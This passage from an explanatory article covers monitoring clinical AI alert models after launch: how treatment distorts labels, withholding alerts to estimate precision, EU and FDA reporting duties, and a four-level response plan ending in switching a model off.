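Treatment can also remove labels. The Stanford models predict laboratory results so that doctors can skip unnecessary tests. If a doctor cancels a test because the prediction is confident, no result exists to check it against. The remaining tests are harder to predict, so the model appears to get worse.

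Detection models have a different problem. An alert can't prevent a seizure that has already started, although prompt treatment may shorten it. But an alert makes someone look at the EEG, and that person may record a seizure that would otherwise have been missed. Similar seizures that don't trigger an alert stay unrecorded. If the team takes its labels from clinical records, sensitivity will look too high, which is another reason to sample periods without alerts.

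The cleanest remedy is to withhold a small random share of alerts, an option Corbin and colleagues built into their software. If a system hides 100 of 1,000 alerts and 40 of the hidden alerts precede hypotension, the estimated precision is 40%, with an interval of about 30% to 50%. Staff can still notice falling pressure and treat it themselves, so the estimate isn't quite the untreated risk. Withholding alerts for a dangerous heart rhythm would be hard to justify. The team can instead record every treatment, report precision separately for treated and untreated alerts, and keep the silent trial as its best estimate of accuracy without the influence of alerts. But treated and untreated patients differ, so comparing them won't give the true precision either.

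### Legal duties

The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to collect and analyse data on a device's performance and safety throughout its life. In the United States, manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). These duties apply to medical devices in general, and neither sets a maximum false-alarm rate for a seizure detector, so a hospital still needs to set its own limits.

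Authorisation is also weak evidence that a device improves care. HealthDay's *Huge gap exists between regulatory authorization, clinical validation of AI medical devices* (2026) reports a study of 1,357 AI devices authorised by the FDA. Only three had been evaluated for clinical effectiveness, and 2.5% were linked to a registered prospective trial.

### A response plan

Monitoring is useful only if someone has the authority to act on the results. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of how hospitals oversee AI, found many calls for clear ownership and rules for retiring models, but little direct evidence of how organisations handle either. A team can agree on four levels of response before launch.

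| Response | When to use it | What to do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Investigate | A measure crosses its limit, or staff report a problem | Check the feed first, then review a sample of alerts and compare wards, devices and software versions |
| Adjust | The team knows the cause and has tested a fix by replay | Run the corrected version silently beside the old one before replacing it |
| Restrict | The problem affects one ward, device or group of patients | Stop alerts there and continue elsewhere |
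| Switch off | The model misses too many events, or false alarms interfere with care | Stop all alerts, tell staff and return to the previous way of monitoring |

If a software update stops the model from detecting anything, the ward should switch the model off at once and investigate afterwards. If a small rise in the alert rate comes from two patients, reviewing those two may be enough.

Restricting or switching off a model carries risks because staff may have come to rely on it. If nurses have checked the EEG less often since the detector was introduced, patients could be worse off after it is switched off than they were before they had it. The plan should therefore specify who takes over the checks and how the ward is told of the change, including at night. The person on duty needs permission to switch off the alerts without waiting for a committee.

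The software can keep scoring and logging while the alerts are off. The team can then test a correction on the signals that caused the problem and run it in a new silent trial, with the same limits as the first, before turning the alerts back on.
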